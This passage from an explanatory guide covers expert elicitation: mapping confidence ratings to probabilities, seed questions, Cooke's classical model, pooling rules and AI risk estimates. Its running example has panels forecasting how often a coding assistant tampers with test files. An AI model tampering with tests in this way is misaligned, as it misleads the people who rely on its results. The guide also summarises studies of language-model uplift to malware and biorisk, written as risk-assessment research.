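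Using the ratings clearly helped. Without them, a classifier trained on the annotators' first choices scored 71.0 on the F1 measure, a summary of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100. With the hand-set scale it scored 73.7, and adding the annotators' second choices raised this to 74.5. Adjusting for each annotator's reliability raised it to 75.2. On a second collection, of 1,480 articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation, the same adjustment lowered the score from 71.1 to 70.4 and made the classifier's calibration worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the ten categories, the longer confidence scale and the small overlap between annotators, which left too few shared articles to judge anyone's reliability. Results also varied a lot between test runs, so neither change is strong evidence about whether the adjustment helps. A more fundamental limitation, which they acknowledge,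 is that annotators who make the same mistakes will appear reliable.

### Testing the map on fresh cases

A map scores better on the predictions used to fit it than on new ones, because it also fits some of their random variation. The table compares the methods on the 200 predictions using two tests. In the second test, the analyst removes one prediction, fits the map to the other 199, scores the map on the removed prediction, and repeats this for all 200.

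| Map | Probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 | Brier score, same predictions | Brier score, each prediction left out in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by 5 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| Overall rate, ignoring ratings | 0.705 throughout | 0.208 | 0.210 |
| Observed rates | 0.80, 0.60, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.202 | 0.213 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.617, 0.617, 0.617, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.203 | 0.209 |
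| Shrinkage | 0.737, 0.642, 0.621, 0.701, 0.786 | 0.202 | 0.210 |
| Logistic scaling | 0.527, 0.594, 0.657, 0.715, 0.767 | 0.205 | 0.209 |

Using the observed rates as probabilities works as well as any other method on the data used to calculate them, but on new predictions it does worse than ignoring the ratings. Isotonic regression and logistic scaling perform slightly better than the other methods, but the differences are so small that 200 more predictions could easily change the ranking. Most of the improvement comes from not dividing the ratings by five to get probabilities.

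When several experts have judged the same case, leaving out one answer at a time is not enough, because the other experts' results would reveal whether the case was easy. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, therefore left out all the answers to a case together. Their data were 503 usable answers from 171 neuroscientists on 100 cases. For each case, an expert saw two versions of a study's abstract, one real and one with altered results, picked the one they thought was real, and set a confidence slider, recorded as 1 to 100.

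For one of their models, the researchers cut the slider at 33 and 66 to make three levels.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Middle of the slider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 174 | 63.2% | about 17% |
| Moderate | 185 | 66.5% | about 50% |
| High | 144 | 81.9% | about 83% |

Treating the slider value as a probability would have been about right for the "high" level but far too low for "moderate" and "low". Answers rated "low" were still correct 13 percentage points more often than guessing would be. The low and moderate levels differ by less than their sampling error, so the conversion effectively has two levels, "high" and everything else.

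Yáñez and colleagues chose the cutpoints because they gave good agreement between confidence and accuracy. That is a reasonable way to build a mapping from ratings to probabilities, but the same table can't also test the mapping. Anyone who wants to use these three percentages for other neuroscientists should first check them on new answers.

Cutting a slider into three levels also discards information, because 67 and 100 become the same answer. The researchers' other model, a logistic regression, used the slider directly. It counted confidence as positive if the expert chose the first abstract and negative if she chose the second, so confidence near zero gives each abstract a probability near 50%, apart from any general preference for one side. This model predicted better than the three-level model when they combined an expert with a language model. They suspect that cutting the slider partly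 explains the difference, although the models also differed in other ways.

A map from confidence ratings to probabilities can predict well on fresh cases and still fail in a new study. If the new questions are harder, the experts may be right less often at every rating. A map can therefore be relied on only for the experts, scale and kind of question that produced it. Similarly, one map may not work for ratings given both before and after people see an explanation.

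### Spreading the remaining probability over several options

When a question has more than two options, the probability left over from the expert's chosen option has to be divided among the others. Suppose an expert predicts that a model will choose A rather than B or C, and a map fitted to earlier three-option questions converts her confidence rating to 0.70. A map fitted to pass-or-fail tests would be unsuitable, because guessing among three options is right only a third of the time. Splitting the remaining 0.30 evenly gives B and C 0.15 each.

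Her past mistakes may justify splitting the leftover probability unevenly. If she has wrongly predicted A ten times, and the model actually chose B eight times and C twice, the leftover 0.30 becomes 0.24 for B and 0.06 for C. This lowers the log loss from 1.90 to 1.43 if the answer is B, but raises it to 2.81 if the answer is C. Ten mistakes are a small sample, so the analyst could add five imaginary mistakes of each kind, which gives 0.195 for B and 0.105 for C.

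Kerrigan and colleagues developed this idea for people who give an answer with no confidence rating. They use a confusion matrix, a table of how often a person gives each answer for each true answer. Suppose she says A for 70% of the cases where A is true, 20% of those where B is true and 5% of those where C is true. If the three are equally common, Bayes' rule amounts to dividing each figure by their sum, 95%. When she says A, the probabilities of A, B and C are therefore 74%, 21% and 5%.

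Recording how often the expert says "A" when each of A, B and C is true lets the analyst adjust for different base rates. If B is true in 60% of new cases and A and C in 20% each, multiplying the recorded rates by these base rates gives 0.70 × 0.2 for A, 0.20 × 0.6 for B and 0.05 × 0.2 for C. Scaled to sum to 1, the probabilities when she says "A" are 52% for A, 44% for B and 4% for C. A plain count of what was true when she said "A" in past cases would not reflect the new base rates.

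The drawback is that the matrix grows quickly, from nine cells for three options to 100 for ten and 256 for sixteen. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore start with imaginary counts that favour correct answers and treat all mistakes as equally likely, and the estimates shift as real mistakes accumulate. In their image experiments, ten labelled images were enough for a person and a classifier together to outperform either alone. But ten images are too few to show which of ten classes a person tends to confuse, so that result must have come mostly from the starting assumptions and the classifier's own probabilities. A simpler version that used only each person's overall accuracy also learned quickly, but fitted the data less well than the full matrix.

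Wu and colleagues used a cruder rule. They assigned all the remaining probability to the annotator's second choice, if there was one, and otherwise spread it evenly across the other categories. When there is a second choice, every category beyond the top two gets zero, which is harmless for training a classifier but could produce an infinite log loss in a study of forecasts.

### Words such as "likely" are ratings too

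An analyst can convert a verbal rating such as "likely" into a probability by asking people what number they mean by it, or by counting how often the things they call "likely" turn out to be true. Van der Gaag and colleagues used the first method to build their scale for the Amsterdam cancer specialists. That method shows how people understand the word, but checking whether their use of it is calibrated requires the second.

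*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) uses the first method. The researchers ranked phrases from radiology reports by certainty and then converted the ranking into probabilities with an S-shaped curve. The curve is based on ratings from two radiologists, who placed "less likely" and "most likely" on a scale from 0 to 100 in ten example sentences each. The instructions warned them that the answer might depend on the sentence. The resulting map is quick to build, but at that stage nobody had compared it with patients' actual conditions.

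People also disagree about which probabilities verbal expressions of certainty stand for. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports a comparison in which speakers of different languages gave numerical ranges for these expressions. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to expressions of low certainty, while Japanese speakers gave lower values to expressions of high certainty. An international panel may therefore need a separate conversion from words to probabilities for each language.

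Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*. They started with a survey of how radiologists interpret common phrases, and described each phrase by a Beta distribution instead of a single number, because a word like "likely" covers a range of probabilities and readers interpret it differently. They then compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital with reports on CT scans of the same patients. They treated the CT reports as the truth, since CT scans show more detail.

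Radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used words like "possibly" and overconfident when they wrote "likely". They were generally underconfident about atelectasis (the partial collapse of a lung) and overconfident about infection. Individual radiologists also had favourite words, one preferring "may" and another "likely", so converting "likely" into a single probability would hide differences between diseases and between radiologists.

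Radiologists cannot easily write "63% likely" in a report, so the researchers produced a map from the words radiologists use to the words they should use instead. For fluid in the lungs, for example, the map replaces "present" and "likely" with "may". They fitted the map to half of the reports and tested it on the other half, where it improved both calibration and the Brier score. It is unclear whether radiologists could or would follow such advice. A language model extracted the findings and phrases from the reports and was less accurate on the CT reports, so some of the findings treated as true are wrong. Patients who need both scans are also unlikely to be typical.

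### When confidence carries no information

Every conversion map relies on people being right more often when they are more confident. A map can correct the probability assigned to each rating, but if experts are as accurate when they give a rating of 2 as when they give a 5, no formula based on those ratings can separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals to rate short descriptions of research ideas as "Top", "Top−", "Good" or "Fair", and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers matched the four grades to four tiers of journal and counted an answer as right if the study had appeared in a journal of that tier. By this measure, the experts were right 36.2% of the time, compared with 25% for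 guessing.

Average confidence was 3.58 for correct judgments and 3.46 for incorrect ones. Across all 384 ratings, the Spearman correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.056, which was not statistically different from zero (P = 0.273). This measure runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the ratings. Familiarity with the topic predicted correctness no better, with a correlation of 0.013.

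Dividing the ratings by five would have given these experts an average probability of 70%, almost twice their success rate. A fitted map would be much better calibrated because it would give about 36% to every rating, but the ratings would then have no effect on the probabilities. A more flexible map might give slightly different probabilities to different ratings, but most of those differences would probably disappear on new cases.

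The experts may still have had some insight into their own accuracy. With 384 ratings, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.16, a range that includes the 0.15 correlation in the 200 invented predictions above. The scoring also counted a miss by one tier as fully wrong, and an expert's confidence may have reflected how close she was. In a larger group of 174 junior researchers, who gave 2,530 ratings, the correlation was 0.095, which is clearly above zero but too weak to be of much use.

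Confidence could be somewhat informative on this task. On the same set of ideas, language models that Gong and colleagues had trained on publication records gave their correct predictions a probability 0.067 higher, on average, than their incorrect ones. In the study by Alufaisan and colleagues, people's confidence was also informative, with a correlation of 0.48 between confidence and accuracy within individuals. This correlation is not comparable with 0.056, because it relates each rating to a person's average accuracy at that rating, which removes most of the luck in single answers. The participants also learned after every choice whether they had been right, which may have taught them when to be confident.

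Organisers can check whether confidence ratings improve the predictions by refitting the map from ratings to probabilities with every rating set to the same value. When Yáñez and colleagues removed confidence from their model in this way, its predictions got worse for the neuroscience abstracts, but not for a set of noisy photographs that people had rated with low, medium or high confidence. If removing the ratings does not worsen the score on fresh cases, the best available probability is the expert's usual success rate on similar questions. It is better to run this check with seed questions before the main study, while there is still time to change the question or the panel.

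## Testing calibration and combining several experts

After collecting several experts' answers and converting any ratings into probabilities, the organisers have to work out how far to trust each expert and how to combine the answers. These tasks overlap because one method of combining answers gives more weight to experts who did well on a test. The best-known version of this method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. According to Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, researchers have since used it in more than a hundred panels, on subjects from volcanoes to investment banking.

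### Choosing seed questions

The test consists of seed questions, which are useful only if the experts do not know the answers. Suppose a panel has to estimate the percentage of tasks on which version 2.1 of the coding assistant will tamper with a test file. A good seed question would be "On what percentage of tasks will version 2.0 tamper with a test file in the trial that ends next week?"

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank seed questions by subject and timing. The best ones concern the same subject as the real questions and have an answer that nobody knows yet. Questions about past results in a neighbouring subject are a last resort. Most studies use questions between these extremes, such as ones about unpublished results from the same field. One panel had to judge how a parasite would affect an oyster species in which it had never been studied.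 The panel's seed questions covered the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

General knowledge questions make poor seed questions. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better on them than other people, and that the results do not predict how well experts judge quantities in their own field. A seed question should require the expert to weigh several uncertainties, as the real questions do, and should use the same format. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were good at stating ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

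The original advice was to use eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 real questions, though they say this is based on experience, not research on fatigue.

Keeping the answers to seed questions from the experts can be harder than finding them. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, describe a 2017 study for the Australian Department of Defence, which wanted to know how many aircraft of a new type it would lose. The organisers emailed the questions to the experts and told them not to look up the sources of the seed questions, but the spreadsheet contained links to those sources. Some experts took the links for background reading. Of the 20 experts who completed the study, 11 had read or already knew at least one source, and the researchers had to leave them out of the main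 analysis. If the answers already exist, it is safer to have someone sit with each expert, in person or by video. Questions about the future avoid this problem, but the answers may not be available in time. For one question about rainfall at a weather station, the defence team had to estimate the answer from other stations nearby.

### The classical model, step by step

In the classical model, experts estimate quantities, such as a percentage or a number of failures. For each quantity, the expert states a 5% point, a 50% point and a 95% point, which are the values she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The 5% and 95% points are the ends of her 90% interval. The three points divide the possible values into four ranges, to which she has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

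The analyst then counts how many of the true answers to the seed questions fell into each range. Write s₁ to s₄ for the observed shares and p₁ to p₄ for 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The mismatch between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄),

where an empty range adds nothing. D is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart.

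With M seed questions, the analyst calculates 2 × M × D and looks it up in a standard table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives a p-value, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. The classical model uses the p-value as the expert's calibration score, also called statistical accuracy. Higher scores are better.

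Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions and the true values fall into the four ranges 2, 3, 3 and 2 times. Each outer range adds 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277 to D, and each inner range adds 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = −0.122. D is therefore 0.311. Multiplying by 20 gives 6.22, and the p-value is about 0.10. The table shows other possible results.

| True values in each range | Inside the 90% interval | 2 × M × D | p-value |
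|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 of 10 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 8 of 10 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

Nobody can score 1 on ten questions, because 5% of ten is half a question. The best possible score is 0.83.

An expert could do well on this test with uselessly wide intervals, so the model also scores how much her answers narrow things down. For each question, the analyst sets a range of possible values. It usually runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, including the true answer if it lies further out, plus a tenth of that distance at each end. For a percentage, it can simply be 0 to 100. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this range that the expert's four ranges take up, her information score is

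0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄),

averaged over the questions. An expert who states 30%, 50% and 70% scores 0.55, and one who states 40%, 50% and 60% scores 1.15. The measure has its oddities. Somebody who states 15%, 17% and 75% also scores 1.15, although her interval is three times as wide, because she has put nearly half of her probability between 15% and 17%.

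An expert's weight is proportional to her p-value multiplied by her information score. Suppose the expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 has an information score of 1.2, and a colleague with counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0 has a score of 0.6. The products are 0.12 and 0.33, so the first expert gets 27% of the weight and the second 73%. For each real question, the analyst averages their distributions with these weights to get the final distribution. In a common variant, the analyst recalculates the information score for every question, so an expert gets less weight on questions where she is unsure.

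Most studies also give no weight to experts whose p-value falls below a cutoff. The analyst tries every cutoff that would change the result, scores each combined distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff with the highest score.

The model suits questions about shares and amounts better than yes-or-no questions. Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no questions, but Hanea and Nane say it has had few applications and needs many more seed questions. For single probabilities, organisers can compare experts by their Brier scores on the same seed questions.

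### What ten questions can show

Ten questions are enough to expose severe overconfidence. If an expert's 90% intervals contain the true value only half the time, she will miss on three or more of the ten questions in about 95% of tests, compared with 7% for a calibrated expert. Milder overconfidence is harder to detect. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the true value 70% of the time will still miss on two or fewer questions in 38% of tests.

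Ten questions are too few to rank experts who are all reasonably good. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who give identical answers except for four 50% points. The first expert's counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1. The second expert's four points exactly match the true values. An exact match counts towards the lower range, so her counts are 1, 6, 2 and 1, and she scores 0.39 to the first expert's 0.83, even though her best estimates were more accurate. Hanea and Nane conclude that such a difference does not show that one expert is much better than the other. But the weighting formula would still give the second expert about half as much weight if their information scores were equal.

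The chi-squared table is also inaccurate for so few questions. Calculating the p-value exactly, from the probabilities of the possible sets of counts, gives 0.06 instead of 0.10 for counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, and 0.74 instead of 0.55 for 0, 5, 5 and 0. In the example above, using the exact p-values would cut the first expert's weight from 27% to 14%.

The test also assumes that the questions are independent. If all ten come from one trial of the assistant, an expert who has misunderstood how the trial worked may miss on every question for that one reason. Scores from studies with different numbers of seed questions are not directly comparable, because the same degree of overconfidence produces a lower p-value when there are more questions.

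### Most experts' intervals are too narrow

Colson and Cooke collected 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in which 320 experts each answered 7 to 17 seed questions. Only 87 experts had a p-value above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In roughly a fifth of the studies, no expert reached 0.05.

In the Australian defence study, the typical expert among the nine who had not seen the sources gave 90% intervals that contained the true value for five of 14 seed questions, or 36%. That figure is imprecise with so few experts, but even the upper end of the researchers' range, 29% to 71%, is well below 90%. Neither years of experience nor self-ratings predicted which experts did better.

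Averaging the nine experts' distributions with equal weights greatly improved calibration. The average's 90% interval contained the true value for 13 of the 14 questions, and the average's p-value was 0.53, higher than any individual's. Much of the improvement came from wider intervals. The typical expert's interval covered 31% of the span of the whole group's answers, while the average's covered 63%. The experts had been overconfident around different values, so an average that covered all of their intervals usually included the true value. On the classical model's combined score, which rewards narrow intervals as well as calibration, the average scored 0.41 and the best individual 0.10.

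### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

When each expert gives a single probability, the simplest way to pool the probabilities is to take their mean. If one expert says 90% and another 50%, the mean is 70%. The mean's Brier score equals the average of the experts' Brier scores minus the variance of their probabilities. If the event happens, the two experts score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, and the mean scores 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance, and it is the same if the event does not happen. The mean therefore never scores worse than the experts do on average, although the best expert may still do better.

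Another rule is to average the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The logarithms are 2.197 and 0, their average is 1.099, and converting back gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

The rules differ most when somebody is nearly certain. If the first expert moves from 90% to 99.9%, the mean rises only from 70% to 75%, but the log-odds average rises from 75% to 97%. The larger rise is right if she has seen something close to proof, but dangerous if she is careless about the ends of the scale. With log-odds averaging, a single report of 0% also forces the pooled probability to zero, whatever the others report. The table includes the median, which doesn't depend on how extreme an outlier is.

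| Reports | Mean | Log-odds average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| 99.9%, 50% | 75% | 97% | 75% |
| 80%, 70%, 70%, 60%, 1% | 56% | 44% | 70% |

In the last row, the answer depends on whether the expert who said 1% knows something the others do not. A formula cannot determine this, so it is better to ask her.

A similar choice arises with whole distributions. Suppose one expert's three points are 5%, 15% and 25%, and another's are 40%, 50% and 60%. Averaging the points gives 22.5%, 32.5% and 42.5%, an interval that contains neither expert's best estimate. Averaging the distributions gives about 6%, 35% and 59%, which preserves the disagreement.

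Averaging the points is quicker and gives narrower intervals, but the evidence favours averaging the distributions. Colson and Cooke found that averaging the points produced a p-value below 0.05 in 18 of their 33 studies, whereas the lowest p-value for equally weighted distributions was 0.04. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues found a smaller gap in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, where 58 people in eight groups predicted conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. In the typical group, the 90% intervals contained the true value 77% of the time when the points were averaged and 85% when the distributions were averaged.

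### When to push the pooled value outwards

A pooled probability can be too cautious even when every expert is well calibrated. Suppose the probability of tampering is 50% before anyone looks at the evidence. Two testers then read separate logs, and each arrives at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the logs are independent evidence, someone who had read both would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. But averaging the testers' probabilities or their log odds still gives 70%.

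If both testers had read the same log, however, 70% would be right, because the second opinion adds nothing. Forecasters "extremize" a pooled probability by moving it further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor. In this example, the factor should be 2 if the testers read separate logs and 1 if they read the same log. Real experts nearly always share some of their evidence, so the right factor is in between. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) summarises a series of papers that found that weighted averages of forecasts are underconfident when the forecasters draw on diverse information.

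The adjustment should move the pooled value away from the base rate, which may not be 50%. Suppose that earlier versions tampered on 10% of tasks, and two testers with separate logs both estimate a 30% chance of tampering. Each has found evidence that makes tampering more likely than usual, and combining the two independent findings gives 62%. Doubling the log-odds of 30% would move the value away from 50% instead, wrongly lowering it to 16%.

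Overconfident experts are another reason for caution, because averaging partly corrects their exaggeration and pushing the average towards 0 or 1 would restore it. Organisers with many seed questions can fit the factor to the results and test it on new questions. If they have only 10 or 15 seed questions, or don't know how much evidence the experts share, leaving the average alone seems wiser.

Asking experts for their reasons helps when combining their judgments. In Srinivasan and colleagues' mathematical model, people who see only each other's probabilities cannot tell which evidence they have in common, and may count it twice. Those who also see the reasons can separate new evidence from old, and the group approaches the truth faster. The result is theoretical, but it gives a reason to let experts talk before they give their final answers.

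### Two procedures with discussion: IDEA and SHELF

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first studies the question and answers alone. For a quantity, she gives the lowest and highest plausible values and her best estimate, then says how confident she is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. For the probability of a single event, she gives only the lowest, highest and best values. The organisers show everyone the group's answers without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the differences, but the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then answers again in private, and the organisers combine these second answers with a formula, usually an equally weighted average.

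The fourth question lets analysts convert all the intervals to the same level. If an expert's best estimate is 20%, her range is 10% to 30% and she is 60% confident in it, the usual method stretches both sides by a factor of 1.5 (90/60) to get a 90% interval of 5% to 35%. Earlier research found that this format reduces overconfidence compared with asking for a 90% interval directly. But the stretching is a crude calculation, and the experts should see the new interval before they answer again. In the defence study, some ranges became so wide that they gave very little information.

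In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts agree on a distribution instead of having their judgments combined by a formula. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling* (Hicks, Colson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the steps with a factory example. After training and a review of the evidence, each expert privately gives a lower and an upper bound, and should be surprised if the true value falls outside them. The analyst in the example gave bounds of 1 and 100 faulty items in a batch of 1,000. Each expert then gives a median, which the facilitator tests by asking which side of it she would rather bet on. The analyst chose 13, then split the ranges below and above it into equally likely parts at 5 and 27. Asking for the bounds first is meant to stop experts from staying too close to a best estimate.

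In SHELF, software fits a distribution to each expert's numbers, and the group compares and discusses the results. The experts then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. Experts can accept this more easily than a demand that they all believe the same thing, since each can keep her own opinion and still agree on what an outsider would conclude. But the method gives the facilitator a great deal of influence, and it takes long enough that panels are usually small.

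Some evidence suggests that discussion helps. After the IDEA discussion in the defence study, eight of the nine experts had better-calibrated intervals, which typically held two or three more of the 14 true values than before. Six of the nine still had p-values below 0.05. The equally weighted average improved only slightly, from a combined score of 0.41 to 0.49, because averaging had already removed most of the overconfidence. This suggests that a panel that cannot meet can get most of the benefit by averaging private answers.

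Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report a larger test in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. In a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency started in 2011, 150 people used IDEA over four years to predict political and military events. Most had better Brier scores after discussion. Those who posted more comments and links tended to score better, though the more diligent people may simply have been better forecasters. Neither study had a control group that answered twice without talking, so some of the improvement may come from thinking again.

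### Should better performers count for more?

The strongest argument for performance weights is that experts differ so much. Colson and Cooke describe a study in which nine experts estimated what invasive species had cost the North American Great Lakes. Their p-values on 13 seed questions ranged from about 0.000000002 to 0.45. Weighting the experts equally gave a combined p-value of 0.044. The classical model gave 65% of the weight to one expert, 35% to another and none to the other seven, and the combined p-value was 0.93.

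Giving seven out of nine experts no weight looks harsh, but it is not unusual. In 13 of the 33 studies, Colson and Cooke's preferred version of the model gave all the weight to one expert. Supporters reply that an expert with zero weight often knows much the same as those who remain, and that every expert's answers help set the range of possible values. Decision makers may still find it hard to explain why they convened a panel and then used one member's numbers.

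A more serious problem is that the 0.93 comes from the same 13 questions that determined the weights. The defence study has the same weakness. Its performance weights raised the combined score before discussion from 0.41 to between 0.55 and 0.71, mainly by narrowing the intervals. The intervals contained the true answer for 13 of 14 questions with or without weights. After discussion, two of the four weighted versions did worse than equal weights, even on the questions used to fit them. In the reef study, weighting also narrowed the intervals but hardly changed their calibration, and Hemming and colleagues stress that weighting does not guarantee an improvement.

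A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the others to score the result. Colson and Cooke report that across many such splits, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Hanea and colleagues cite a wider count from the same research, 54 of 73. These are too many wins to be explained by chance, although the model's inventor helped carry out the analyses. How the questions are split also matters. Some researchers remove one question at a time, but Cooke objects that this is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight just before the test on that question.

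This evidence does not answer the critics' main objection. According to Hanea and colleagues, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure to be a basis for weighting, and that only experiments could settle whether weighting works. Splitting the seed questions shows that performance on some of them predicts performance on others, which tend to be similar, but it cannot show that the same experts will do better on the real questions. Researchers later learned the answers to the real questions in only two of the 45 studies done up to 2006, and in none of the 33 later ones.

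Hanea and colleagues share this concern but argue that imperfect evidence about experts is better than none. Their tournament provides a more direct test because its real questions had answers within about a year. From the third year on, the organisers put the previous year's best forecasters into one group without telling them. That group had the best average score each year, which suggests that skill persists, but its lead was not statistically significant. In 2013–14, the researchers also applied the classical model's weights within the group. This improved the score slightly, but the gain was not significant either, and they had fitted the weights to the same questions.

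Bolger and Rowe preferred to let the group settle the matter by discussion, which lets experts judge each other's evidence directly and requires no seed questions. Hicks and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Cameron Williams and two colleagues in which SHELF's agreed judgements could do better than performance weights or other formulas. Supporters of formulas reply that a confident speaker can sway a group, that groups may become more extreme or more certain than the evidence justifies, and that a second panel might agree on something else. They can also point out that agreed distributions can be tested by having a SHELF panel answer seed questions as a group and checking whether its 90% intervals contain the truth about nine times in ten.

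For most studies, an equally weighted average of the experts' private second answers is a sensible default. It needs no seed questions and protects well against individual overconfidence. Performance weights become more attractive with at least 15 closely matched seed questions, especially if the equally weighted intervals are too wide to guide a decision. The organisers should choose the rule before they see the answers, since anyone who tries six rules on one panel will probably find one that gives a convenient result. They can still publish the results from the other rules. In the Great Lakes study, equal and performance weights led to similar best estimates, but the 90% intervals were on average 34% wider with equal weights. The choice of weights would therefore have mattered more to someone preparing for the worst case than to someone who needed only a typical cost.

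## Estimating AI risks that have no track record

Seed questions, Brier scores and performance weights all require known outcomes, but some of the AI risks that people most want to quantify have hardly any. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

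Ten years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence that the lower figure is closer to the truth. The probability of ten such years is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic to multiply the odds in favour of the lower figure by ten.

Researchers can still write careful questions and pool private answers, but they cannot check the result directly. Instead, they split the risk into parts that experts can judge more easily, test the answers for consistency, and look at how well similar people predicted events that have since happened.

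### One step of an attack and one benchmark

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how a language model's performance on a benchmark relates to the chance of real harm. The benchmark, Cybench, has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle serves as a measure of its difficulty.

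The researchers described a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a large American company, and asked experts about only one step, the creation and deployment of malware. They chose five puzzles, which had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and 5½ hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from a language model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They were to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded and that the group could use the model freely. The researchers also gave them a figure of 25%, which professional forecasters in another study had estimated as the chance of success without a language model.

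Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, nine took part and seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two people who had misread the question, which left five complete sets of answers. The two-hour online workshop followed the IDEA procedure. The experts worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation separated. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and enter a first estimate with a short reason, five minutes to discuss the estimates within their group, and two and a half minutes to give a final answer. The table shows the averages of the published final answers.

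| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Lowest and highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% | 25.5%, 30% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% | 27%, 45% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% | 30%, 45% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% | 33%, 60% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% | 38%, 75% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the result as 30% to 35% with the language models of early 2025, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. They also fitted a smooth curve to the answers, but only to illustrate the trend.

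None of the five experts gave an estimate close to the 58% average for the hardest puzzle. Three said 70%, 70% and 75%, and the other two both said 38%. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that a puzzle is one isolated problem while real malware involves many connected ones, so success at puzzles adds little. Asking more experts would not resolve this disagreement, but an "uplift study" might. Such a study measures how much better people do at a realistic task with a model than without one.

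The discussion also pushed the groups apart. For the fourth puzzle, the first answers were 40%, 55% and 60% in group A and 32% and 35% in group B. The final answers were 55%, 60% and 60% in group A and 33% and 33% in group B. The gap between the closest answers from different groups grew from five points to 22. Because people heard only their own group's arguments, the five final answers provide less information than five independent opinions, and an error margin calculated as if they were independent is too narrow. A joint discussion at the end would have let each group respond to the other's argument.

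Some participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty inclined them to raise their estimate each time. Others asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle reliably or had managed it once. The question specified none of this, and the researchers noticed that people were answering on different assumptions.

### Splitting a risk into steps

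Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when they recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach its containment. Regulators then needed numbers to argue that severe accidents were possible but improbable enough. A US study published in 1975 broke accidents down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts that the study drew intense criticism and that the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study's assumptions were explicit, so reviewers could challenge them one at a time.

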